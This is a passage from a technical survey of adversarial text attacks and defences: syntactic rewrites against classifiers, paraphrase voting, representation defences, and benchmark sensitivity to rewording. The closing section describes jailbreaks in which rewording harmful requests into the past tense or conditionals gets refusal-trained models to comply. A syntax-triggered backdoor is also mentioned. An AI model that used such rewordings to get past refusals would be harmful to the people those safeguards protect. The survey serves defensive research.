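| AdvFooler | 45.9% (0.25) | 42.9% (0.15) | 77.5% (0.18) |
| RanMASK | 38.9% (0.36) | 31.7% (0.37) | 78.0% (0.18) |
| TMD | 44.8% (0.26) | 43.7% (0.14) | 70.2% (0.26) |

FreeLB and InfoBERT, which change only how the model trains, gave less than half as much protection against MAYA as against the word-level attacks, and RanMASK gave half as much. SAFER and AdvFooler protected about as well against MAYA as against the word-level attacks, and TMD did at least as well. Even with TMD, the best of the group, accuracy was only 28.0% under MAYA and 51.6% under TextFooler.

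The raw rates exaggerate the gap between the attacks, because the word-level attacks could change at most 30% of the words. P is a fairer comparison, but a low value may just mean that MAYA is strong enough to succeed even after a defence weakens it, whatever kind of change it makes. Hoang and colleagues would have had to run MAYA with only word-level changes against each defence to find out whether restructuring causes the low values.

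AdvFooler's protection also depends partly on how many queries an attacker can make. An attacker can submit each candidate several times and average the scores, which cancels much of the noise. Hoang and colleagues tested this with TextFooler on AG News. With the usual query limit, averaging raised accuracy under attack from 50.1% to 70.2% because the attack ran out of queries. With ten times the limit, accuracy fell to 41.0%, not far above the 36.8% of an undefended BERT. They did not repeat the test with MAYA, but MAYA ranks candidates by the same kind of score, so averaging should help it too. Someone testing their own classifier should switch this noise off or average it out, since it can hide a weakness without removing it.

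### Partial combinations in recent tests

Recent studies test many attacks but rarely combine a rewrite and a substitution in the same text under controlled conditions. *Adversarial GLUE* had already reported separate scores for each category of attack. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition between detectors of machine-written text, whose organisers applied a known set of attacks. The two winning teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts overall. The hardest attacks were look-alike characters, with a detection rate of 49.2%, paraphrasing (60.6%) and synonyms (61.3%). If each text had one version with a paraphrase and another with synonyms, a detector with those rates would catch both versions of between 21.9% and 60.6% of the texts. A single version that combined the two attacks could be even harder to detect.

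Another detector study combines attacks, but apparently only within each family. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) adversarially trains a detector based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, and measures how many machine-written texts it catches while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. The detector caught 69.6% after synonym replacement and 56.1% after word insertion, but 53.3% after a mixture of word-level attacks. At the sentence level, it caught 51.2% after paraphrasing, 52.3% after sentence splitting and 54.0% after sentence fusion, but 48.8% after a mixture. Both mixtures ended up slightly below the hardest of these single attacks, by two to three percentage points. An average over the separate attacks could not be lower than all of them, which suggests that the mixtures make several changes to the same text. A mixture across levels might lower detection further, since the changes would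 have less in common.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* found that combining training methods gave models that score search results and chatbot answers strong protection across attacks, while single methods often helped only in narrow settings. Word swaps suggested by a language model still often raised a text's score, although some of those swaps may have been harmless improvements. The test made one change to each text at a time, so good results in every category don't rule out failures when an attacker makes two changes together.

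A language model asked to rewrite a text freely will change its structure and vocabulary at once, which makes separate and combined attacks harder to distinguish. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rewriting against fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim and then classify it as true or false. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attacker sees only the verdict and gets ten attempts. A rewrite must also pass checks of similarity, core meaning and coherence.

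Against three systems built on modern language models, this attack succeeded 20.0% to 40.3% of the time, while word-level and character-level attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time. Bethany and colleagues call the comparison asymmetric because the smaller edits need probabilities that the systems don't return, so the researchers had to prepare them against substitute models. Taken at face value, these rates mean that counting a success whenever either attack works would raise the total by at most 3.9 percentage points over rewriting alone. That limit doesn't apply to word substitutions made after a rewrite and guided by the real system's verdicts.

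Rewriting succeeded 97.0% of the time against a fourth, older system, which finds its evidence by matching words. Much of this success probably came from new vocabulary, since reordering the same words would barely affect a word match. The success rate of a free rewriter can therefore be a realistic measure of the danger from a combined attack, but a defender can't tell from it whether to work on synonyms, sentence structure or both.

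## Choosing a defence that covers sentence structure

To make a classifier withstand restructured sentences, a defender can change the training data, the text before it reaches the classifier, or the network itself. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against word-level attacks, and good results on those tests are weak evidence that a defence also withstands restructured sentences.

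### Training on rewrites

The most direct defence is to add syntactic rewrites to the training data, giving each the label of its original sentence. Iyyer and colleagues tried this on the two classifiers they had attacked with SCPN. They rewrote both training sets with the templates from their attack, retrained the classifiers on the originals and the rewrites, and repeated the attack. They then ran the same experiment with back-translations.

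| Task | Rewrites used in training and attack | Examples broken | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST) | SCPN | 41.8% → 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| Sentiment (SST) | Back-translation | 20.2% → 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| Entailment (SICK) | SCPN | 33.8% → 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| Entailment (SICK) | Back-translation | 20.4% → 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |

Training on SCPN's rewrites prevented a quarter of the failures in sentiment and two fifths in entailment, with almost no change in test accuracy. Training on back-translations didn't reduce failures in sentiment and slightly lowered accuracy, probably because back-translations vary little in structure. But it worked well on the entailment dataset, SICK, which has simpler sentences.

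Some of the improvement may not be real, because some rewrites are invalid, meaning that they change the correct label. Before retraining, valid rewrites broke about 32.2% of sentiment examples. After retraining, valid and invalid rewrites together broke 31.4%. If all the remaining failures were valid, retraining removed less than one percentage point of errors on valid rewrites and mostly taught the classifier to keep the old label when the meaning had changed. The true gain is probably larger, but measuring it would require a second round of human labelling. In entailment, valid rewrites broke about 26.3% of examples before retraining and at most 19.8% afterwards, so at least six points of the gain appear real.

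Iyyer and colleagues caution that the attack used the same templates as the training data. The experiment therefore can't show whether the classifiers learned to handle new structures or only the twenty in the templates. They expect a larger set of templates, chosen to suit the task, to protect against a wider range of rewrites.

### Training for consistent scores

A classifier can also learn from rewrites without any labels, if training rewards it for scoring all versions of a text alike. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with guard models, which check whether a chatbot's response is safe. A language model paraphrased each response, and the guard model gave each paraphrase i a probability p_i of being safe. Training then minimised

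(1/n) Σ |p_i − p̂|,

where p̂ is a common target for the n paraphrases.

Averaging the paraphrases' scores can give the model the wrong training target. Suppose four paraphrases score 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.98. Three are below 0.5 and so count as unsafe, but the average is 0.52, which would train the model to call all four safe. Pinneri and Louizos instead convert the scores to log-odds and check whether a few are unusually high or low. If a few are unusually high, the target is the 25th percentile, which is about 0.34 in this example. If a few are unusually low, the target is the 75th percentile, and otherwise it is the 40th.

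In their tests, averaging often gave the lowest rate of changed labels, but it also pushed scores upwards and lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a model that labels everything safe never changes its answer. With the adjusted target, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points for the three larger models and 1.4 for the three smaller ones. After training, the smaller ShieldGemma model still labelled only 49.1% of the BeaverTails responses correctly, although its average rate of changed labels was the lowest, at 6.5%.

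Pinneri and Louizos also tested styles that were absent from training, including legalese, Shakespearean English and pirate talk. They grouped responses by whether the model had confidently called the original safe, confidently called it unsafe, or been unsure, and counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. Across six models and three groups, this rate fell in 14 of 18 comparisons and rose in the other four. For the larger Granite Guardian model, it rose from 18.9% to 26.9% among responses confidently called safe. These results concern style more than syntax, since pirate talk replaces many words but may leave sentence structure unchanged.

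Some of the paraphrases may also not keep the original meaning, since the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote and judged them. One response, "Don't let anyone in", became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people to enter. Pinneri and Louizos warn that the training and test paraphrases may share patterns because they come from the same source. They also say that their method addresses natural variation rather than adversarial attacks.

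### Rewriting the text before classification

Instead of retraining the classifier, a defender can put a second model in front of it to remove whatever the attacker has done. ATINTER, the system in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, learns this from attacks by TextFooler. If TextFooler changes a sentence x in k steps, producing x̂_1, …, x̂_k, the rewriter T learns to undo every stage and to leave ordinary text alone:

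T(x̂_i) = x for every i, and T(x) = x.

On film reviews, ATINTER raised the share of initially correct answers that survived TextFooler from 4.8% to 24.0%, but the share that survived BAE barely changed (33.9% to 34.2%). Increasing the rewriter's size from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised average survival over five attacks from 29.4% to 45.9%. All five attacks changed characters or words. ATINTER would probably leave a grammatical passive unchanged, because it has learned to leave ordinary sentences alone and was not trained on passives paired with their active versions.

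A general-purpose language model can restructure text more freely. *Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarise and back-translate each input. The classifier labelled all three versions, and the defence used the majority label. This raised accuracy on news items altered by TextFooler from 4.7% to 79.1%. Replacing GPT-4o with small GPT-2 models trained to imitate it still gave 74.0%, at a lower cost.

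These figures probably overstate the protection, because Jiang and colleagues appear to have attacked the classifier without its defence and then rewritten the resulting texts. An attacker who knows about the defence would search for a text that still causes an error after rewriting. The ATINTER tests were more demanding because the attacker queried the rewriter and classifier together.

Jiang and colleagues tested a backdoor triggered by a sentence structure, though they did not test a syntactic adversarial attack. Rewriting cut the backdoor attack's success rate from 87.4% to 43.7%. When the trigger was a fixed extra sentence, the rate fell from 100% to 13.7%. Rewriting easily removes a sentence that doesn't belong, but it may leave the clause order unchanged if that order is already normal. A defender who relies on paraphrasing to remove an attacker's structure should therefore parse the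 output to check how often the structure has changed.

The rewriter can also create errors. A summary of a long post may omit its one threatening sentence, and a paraphrase may soften an insult until the post looks acceptable. An attacker can look for wording that the rewriter misreads or, if the rewriter is a general-purpose language model, include instructions to it in the post. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* acknowledges that an attacker could target ATINTER itself but doesn't test this, and it urges thorough evaluation before using ATINTER on toxic or hateful text.

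### Voting over several paraphrases

A single bad rewrite does less harm if several others can outvote it. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Have a language model write several paraphrases of the input, and keep the input itself as one more version.
2. Run the classifier on every version.
3. Return the most common label, or average the class probabilities and return the label with the highest average.

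This resembles SAFER's vote over random synonyms, but it has no certificate, because nobody has a formula for how much changing a sentence alters the paraphrases a language model writes.

Voting helps only if the classifier gets most paraphrases right. Suppose there are five paraphrases and the classifier's errors are independent. If it has a 0.7 probability of being right about each, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. Errors are rarely independent in practice, because the paraphraser works from the attacker's text and all five versions may keep the clause order that misleads the classifier.

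O'Brien and colleagues tested the method on texts from unfamiliar sources and did not search for adversarial examples. In their best version, they gave the language model some typical training texts and asked it to rewrite the input in the same style. This raised a BERT classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar texts by 7.2 percentage points for toxicity, 5.1 for sentiment and 1.2 for news topics. Voting over copies of the input with randomly substituted or inserted words slightly lowered average accuracy. However, the rewriting prompt included the instruction to "change the details of the text if necessary", which is risky for moderation, where one detail can determine the label.

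To save computation, O'Brien and colleagues also tried paraphrasing only when the classifier was unsure. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x),

where the sum runs over the labels, and skipped the vote when H(x) was below a threshold. This reduced the number of paraphrases by an average of 57.7% and kept the improvement. An attacker could exploit the shortcut, though. Most searches stop as soon as the label changes, when the classifier is still unsure, so the vote would take place. A search that continued until the classifier was confidently wrong would avoid it.

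Voting can also help newer language models a little. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) tested it with Claude 4.5 Haiku on six sets of tasks, including IMDB reviews. Voting over paraphrases improved accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points over a single answer, at two to six times the cost. Misspelled versions produced disagreement on more questions than paraphrases did (37.8%, compared with 27.4%) but improved accuracy by only 1.2 points. Varying the inputs helped mainly when it preserved their meaning. The tests used ordinary questions and included no attacks, so they don't show whether voting resists adversarial rewrites.

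### Changing the internal representation

A third kind of defence alters the numbers inside the network. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, developed PURE, which removes the direction that dominates a text's word vectors. Let X be the matrix of vectors from the network's last layer, with one row per token (a word or part of a word), and let v_1 be its first principal direction, the one along which the rows are largest overall. PURE replaces X with

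X − (X v_1) v_1ᵀ,

which sets every token's component along v_1 to zero. It then combines the remaining vectors into one vector for the text, and the classifier learns its task in the usual way. The idea is that an attacker can exploit a dominant direction to move a text across the boundary between two labels.

On film reviews, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and under PWWS from 13.8% to 36.0%. The only other attack tested was TextBugger, which changes words and characters, so the study has no results for restructured sentences. The formula doesn't show whether PURE would defend against them either. Reordering the rows of X leaves v_1 the same, so the removal step itself ignores word order. But BERT has already used word order to compute each row, so restructuring a sentence changes the rows.

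Part of PURE's benefit may come from randomness. To save time, it estimates v_1 with a method that uses random numbers. On a paraphrase detection task, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.2% with this version, 3.9% with the exact calculation and 2.3% with no defence. The exact version was also less accurate on unaltered texts, so randomness may help training as well as disrupt the attack. A tester should average repeated answers, as with AdvFooler, to see how much protection remains. PURE was also less effective on the newer Qwen2.5 model, raising accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

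### Protection that carries over, and protection that doesn't

If no defence covers every attack, a defender can try combining several. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* measured how well each kind of training protects against other attacks. The table gives its results for rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. In the two editing attacks, the attacker altered an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. In the last attack, the attacker inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeded if the passage's score rose. The figures are attack success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets.

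| Training | Simple character and word edits | Word swaps suggested by a language model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% (270) | 90.7% (115) | 23.0% |
| Altered word vectors | 91.1% (168) | 94.9% (91) | 20.1% |
| Inserted text | 96.2% (112) | 95.9% (83) | 0.2% |
| Paraphrases | 95.9% (114) | 94.5% (88) | 21.1% |
| Combination | 80.8% (273) | 92.4% (116) | 0.3% |

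Training on simple edits forced the attacker to swap more words, so some protection carried over between the two kinds of small edit, but it did not help against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but made attacks with small edits slightly easier. The combined training left out paraphrases because they had helped so little. It protected against both small edits and inserted sentences, although an attacker with enough steps still succeeded with word swaps more than 90% of the time.

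None of these attacks restructured a sentence. The paraphrase row shows that training rerankers to score paraphrases alike did not protect them against edits and insertions, but not whether it would have helped against paraphrases. In the 2025 comparison of machine-text detectors, such training did help against paraphrases but gave almost no protection against TextFooler. These results suggest it is better to include each kind of attack in training than to rely on one to cover the rest.

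### A worked choice for a moderation classifier

Suppose a forum uses a BERT classifier to label posts as abusive or acceptable, and its operators can retrain it. They could first compare how much each defence lowers the classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts, and check whether anyone has tested it on restructured sentences.

| Defence | Performance on unaltered texts | Extra work for each text | Tested on restructured sentences |
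|---|---|---|---|
| Training on SCPN rewrites | 83.1% → 83.0% (sentiment) | None | Yes, with the training templates |
| Training for consistent scores | 72.5% → 74.5% (larger LLaMA Guard) | None | Paraphrases only, without a search |
| ATINTER | 92.4% → 92.0% (sentiment) | A second network; 95 milliseconds in total, compared with 22 for a retrained classifier | No |
| Vote over three GPT-4o rewrites | 91.7% → 92.1% (news topics) | Three rewrites and three classifications | Only as a backdoor trigger |
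| PURE | 92.1% → 90.9% (sentiment) | About 10% more time | No |
| Combined adversarial training | 61.5 → 62.4 (ranking quality) | None | No, only inserted sentences |

None of these defences reduces accuracy much, so coverage and speed matter more. Training on rewrites is the best starting point because it targets sentence structure directly and adds no processing time per post. The operators should also train on word substitutions, since protection against one kind of change may not extend to the other. They could add a vote over paraphrases later if it still helps when the attacker searches for inputs that fool the whole system.

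The operators should divide their posts into training and test sets before rewriting any of them. Otherwise, one version of a post may end up in the training set and another in the test set.

The operators should also hold out whole types of structure from training and use them in the test. For the post "The idiots next door ruined the party", training could include the passive, "The party was ruined by the idiots next door", while the test includes "It was the idiots next door who ruined the party." Similar structures, such as "was ruined by" and "got ruined by", belong in the same group. After the first test, the operators can swap the groups and retrain, so that every type is held out once. The method of Kostić and colleagues suits this because it labels each grammatical change and keeps the vocabulary, though the operators would have to extend its list of transformations.

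The test should include rewrites from a different language model and from people. Pfründer and colleagues found that people can expose errors that a language model's rewrites do not. In the training data, abusive and acceptable posts should have the same mix of sentence structures. If only abusive posts appear in the passive, the classifier may learn to treat the passive as a sign of abuse.

The operators then need to attack three versions of the classifier: one with no defence, one trained on rewrites and substitutions, and one trained on substitutions alone with the same number of added examples. The last version shows whether any benefit comes from the rewrites or just from more data. The attacks should include:

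- every available structural rewrite of each test post, with trained and held-out structures counted separately;
- a search over free paraphrases that uses the classifier's probabilities and allows at least 1,000 queries per post;
- TextFooler, to check that protection against substitution has survived;
- MAYA, as a combined attack.

Each search should start from scratch against each version. Li and colleagues held the minimum similarity, the number of synonyms per word and the query limit constant across the word-level defences they compared, and it makes sense to do the same here. Their limit on the share of changed words should apply only to TextFooler. The attacks should run in both directions, making abusive posts look acceptable and acceptable posts look abusive. People should check the label of each successful example.

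Comparing trained and held-out structures shows whether the classifier has merely memorised templates. The table gives invented success rates for two possible outcomes and the protection P calculated from them.

| Classifier | Trained structures | Held-out structures | P, trained | P, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| Outcome A | 10% | 38% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Outcome B | 12% | 16% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

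In outcome A, the classifier has memorised the structures it trained on. It handles those but is almost as weak as before on the others. A would score slightly better than B on a test limited to the training templates, like that of Iyyer and colleagues, although B is a much better defence. With 200 initially correct posts per test, the sampling error for each held-out rate is about three percentage points, so the difference between 38% and 16% would not be due to chance.

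The classifier could also overfit to patterns specific to the model that wrote its training data. In that case, P would stay high for held-out structures from that model but fall sharply for rewrites by people or another model. The operators would then need rewrites from more varied sources, because adding templates from the same source would not solve the problem.

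## Sentence structure and the accuracy of general-purpose models

The operators of a moderation classifier can retrain it on rewritten posts, but most people use a general-purpose language model without retraining it, so its accuracy on reworded questions depends on the abilities it already has. Kostić and colleagues tested the effects of new words and new sentence structures separately on 23 such models, and concluded that new words reduce accuracy much more. However, the difference is large on only one of their three benchmarks, and part of it may come from the way they replaced the words.

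### Twenty-three models on three benchmarks

The models ranged from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model answered the original questions, a synonym version and a restructured version of three benchmarks, without seeing any worked examples:

- MMLU, a collection of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects;
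- SQuAD, from which the researchers took 1,000 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer;
- AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, which a language model marks against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

Llama-3.3-70B wrote both versions of each item. In one, it replaced words throughout the item. In the other, it made grammatical changes selected with a parser, such as the passive or extraposition. The table shows the average drop in score and how closely the models' ranking matched the original.

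| Benchmark | Measure | Drop, new words | Drop, new structure | Ranking (τ), new words | Ranking (τ), new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | F1, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | Points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by looking at every pair of models:

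τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

Twenty-three models form 253 pairs, so a τ of 0.99 means about one pair switched order, and a τ of 0.87 means about 16 did.

On MMLU, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 70.7% after word changes and to 78.2% after structural changes, a pattern typical of the stronger models. The AMEGA results are much less clear. Word changes caused a statistically significant drop for nine of the 23 models, and structural changes did so for five. Five other models did slightly better on the restructured questions.

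Structural changes disturbed the SQuAD ranking more than word changes did, although they lowered scores less. GPT-OSS-120b, for instance, rose from 14th place to 9th. Many of the models had similar scores before the changes. On a SQuAD measure that credits answers with a similar meaning, seven models scored between 93.4 and 94.1, so a shift of half a point could move a model several places. MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, and most of the stronger models lost similar amounts, so few changed places.

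Larger models tended to lose more from word changes on MMLU (the correlation between size and loss was 0.84) but less on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67). The pattern was the same for structural changes on MMLU (0.72) and SQuAD (−0.79). The MMLU correlations are positive partly because the smallest models scored too low to lose much. The smallest Gemma scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Among models with higher original scores, size can appear to help. Qwen3-235B lost 9.4 of its 85.5 points (11%), while Qwen3-4B lost 9.7 of its 66.0 (15%).

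### Renamed answers and mild restructuring

In the MMLU question about Abraham Maslow, the synonym version changed all four answer options as well as the question. The correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", which is the name of Maslow's theory, became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The question is now different and harder, because a model must also recognise the theory under a name nobody uses. Llama's instructions were to keep specialist terms, but it didn't always do so, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the rewrites. The judge that Sharma and colleagues used to compare questions had to confirm that "the terminology stays equivalent", and would probably have rejected this rewrite.

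The SQuAD results are consistent with this explanation. The researchers told Llama to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, and the two kinds of rewriting lowered F1 by similar amounts. Exact match, a stricter measure, fell by an average of about 4.2 points with word changes and 2.7 with structural changes. For the four smallest Gemma models, structural changes lowered F1 more than word changes did. Protecting the answer may account for only part of the difference between the SQuAD and MMLU results, because in SQuAD a model can find the answer in the passage without knowing the subject.

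The structural changes were mild, affecting only the main clause of a sentence and leaving the answer options alone. In the Maslow question, "Which of the following approaches expresses this?" became "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" Questions with no suitable sentence stayed as they were, and including them brings the average change closer to zero. If half the MMLU questions were unchanged, for example, the drop among the others would be about 3.3 points instead of 1.64.

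The study shows that its word changes did more harm than its structural changes. It gives weaker support to the broader conclusion that models depend more on vocabulary than on grammar. A fairer comparison would keep the original answer options in both versions and have people check that specialist terms were intact.

### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite. They had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, in three ways: with new words, with a new structure, or freely. Three experts rated a sample of the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models saw no worked examples. A negative figure means accuracy rose.

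| Model | New words | New structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 4.83 | 5.66 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.92 | −2.37 | −2.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.73 | −1.78 | −3.23 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with new structures than with new words, but the average difference was only about a third of a point. New words lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 9.3 points on MMLU in the study by Kostić and colleagues and by 0.83 points here, so how a researcher rewrites the questions can affect accuracy more than whether the rewrite changes words or structure.

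GPT-5's losses are hard to interpret because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, and it also lost 3.7 points when they only added spaces around punctuation. Much of its drop may therefore have little to do with wording. The other models' small losses may understate the effect of rewording because, as Romanou and colleagues acknowledge, GPT-4o could have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

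Most other studies don't separate the effects of changing words from those of changing structure. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five free paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks and kept the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better. The models' rankings hardly changed, with τ above 0.9 on every benchmark. But on 15–30% of questions, the average model gave at least two different answers across the six versions.

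*Brittlebench* reports less reassuring results on rankings, partly because it counts any change in order. A single alteration to the prompts changed the order of six open models in 63% of cases. One swap between neighbours counts as a change, and with only six models it lowers Spearman's rank correlation to 0.94. The average correlation was 0.87 after word paraphrases and 0.84 after structural ones, equivalent to two or three such swaps.

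*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) runs a similar test on clinical questions, replacing medical terms in one set of prompts and altering the syntax in another. Its categories are looser, because the syntactic changes can include substituting "conceptually similar phrases". A wrong diagnosis after such a change could therefore be due to the words rather than the syntax.

Memorisation may also explain these drops. Public benchmarks may have been in a model's training data, and a model that had memorised a question's exact wording would benefit less from this when the question was reworded. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% on original questions to 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions with indirect references. Qwen3-235B had the highest original score, 83.3%, and lost 14.6 points on the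 indirect versions, while GPT-4o lost nothing. Lunardi and colleagues also suspect memorisation, because more models tended to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33) and, with only six benchmarks, not significant.

Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because rewording often corrects wrong answers as well. *Same Question, Different Answers* found this in 13 models. These corrections can offset new errors, which is one reason average accuracy can hide how many answers change.

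### Average accuracy and the worst rewrite

Let R_i be the set of valid versions of question i, and let c(x′) be 1 if the model answers version x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For N questions, two measures of accuracy are

A_average = (1/N) Σ_i (1/|R_i|) Σ_{x′∈R_i} c(x′)

and

A_worst = (1/N) Σ_i min_{x′∈R_i} c(x′).

Average accuracy measures how well a model does when a user happens to phrase a question in one of several ways. Worst-case accuracy counts a question only if the model answers every version correctly, since an attacker can find the worst phrasing. If each question has ten versions and a model always fails on exactly one of them, its average accuracy is 90% and its worst-case accuracy is zero.

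Real models show a smaller but still substantial gap between average and worst-case accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original questions correctly. Its average over the paraphrases was 73.7%, but it answered every version correctly for only 58.5% of questions. The average alone would show a loss of 2.6 points, compared with 17.8 in the worst case.

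The average changes so little because gains offset most of the losses. When *Same Question, Different Answers* took GPT-4.1's most common result across all versions of a question, 5.8% of its originally correct answers became wrong and 13.5% of its other answers became correct. That is a loss of 4.4% and a gain of 3.2% of all questions, or a net loss of about one percentage point. Tran (2026) reports a similar result in *perturber*, a tool for altering prompts. Swapping easily confused words in multiple-choice science questions changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged.

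Worst-case figures are more sensitive to bad paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they judged. If the other 2% were invalid and the errors were independent, about 15% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one invalid paraphrase. Invalid paraphrases could account for some of the 17.8-point drop, though not all of them would cause a wrong answer. The worst-case figure also falls as testers add more paraphrases, so it should be reported with the number used.

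These paraphrases also weren't written to make the model fail. A paraphraser trained to cause errors, like the one Yu and colleagues built, is a harder test. Their analysis gives little sign that complicated sentences caused the errors. Among valid paraphrases tested on Qwen2.5-3B, those that caused errors and those that didn't had similar lengths and similarly deep grammatical trees. But sentences with equally deep trees can have quite different structures, so this doesn't rule out an effect of particular constructions.

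Kostić and colleagues chose transformations at random, without regard to how a model had answered, so they measured ordinary sensitivity. An attacker who chose the structure deliberately might cause a larger drop than the 1.64 points they found. To estimate how large, a tester could produce every suitable transformation of each MMLU question, keeping the words and answer options unchanged, and count a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. The tester should also repeat the original question the same number of times as a control.

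### Reasoning and newer models

Models that reason at length before answering seem more stable, though still far from fully stable. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B answered every version correctly for 44.1% of questions without extended reasoning and 69.8% with it. The gain is large, although the two figures come from somewhat different subsets of questions. Reasoning helped less with damaged text. When Romanou and colleagues introduced typos, deleted common words or inserted extra spaces, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.38 with it.

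The newest models in these two direct comparisons of words and structure are small versions of GPT-5 in one, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other. All date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Those may lose less accuracy on an average paraphrase, as Claude Opus 4.5 already did, but a small average loss would not show how much they lose on the worst paraphrase.

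## Refusals that depend on the grammatical form of a request

A language model that refuses harmful requests is in effect a classifier with two labels, "refuse" and "comply". Developers teach it to tell them apart during post-training, the stage after it has learned from large amounts of text, partly by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. If most requests in that stage have the same grammatical form, the model may learn to refuse harm mainly in that form. An adversarial example here is a reworded request that still deserves a refusal but gets a harmful answer. Kostić and colleagues found that restructuring exam questions lowered the accuracy of the models they tested by less than three points on average, but the effect on refusals can be much larger.

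### From the past tense to eight forms

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) provided early evidence that refusals can depend on a request's tense. A language model rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the past-tense ones. With a single attempt, the past-tense rate was 57%. The rate for questions about the future was 61%. GPT-4 judged the answers in these results. With a stricter judge, the 88% rate fell to 65%, so some of the answers were borderline.

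The past-tense questions differed from the original commands in both tense and sentence type. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated the effects of these two changes. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite each of the same 100 requests in seven other forms: questions in the present, past and future tense, a passive question, a statement, a conditional, and a version built around nouns instead of verbs. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, two from each of eight families. Each model answered every version ten times, and an attack counted as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

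Requests phrased as conditionals succeeded most often against all 16 models, with success rates between 15 (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 (Apertus 8B) percentage points higher than for commands. Larger models weren't reliably less affected, since in three families the larger model had the larger rise. Both forms got ten attempts, so repetition alone can't explain the gap, though it does widen it. For Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model that the researchers studied in more detail, the rise was 60 points over ten attempts and 24 points when the model gave only its single most likely answer.

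However, the rewrites may change more than grammar. Llama was instructed to make the conditional version hypothetical and the noun-based version abstract, and both changes can make a request less direct. Gemma-2 2B refused 98 of the 100 statements, almost as many as the commands. Klerings and colleagues suggest that both forms may express the harmful aim more openly. The models might therefore be responding to directness as well as to grammatical form.

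### Whether the model still detects the harm

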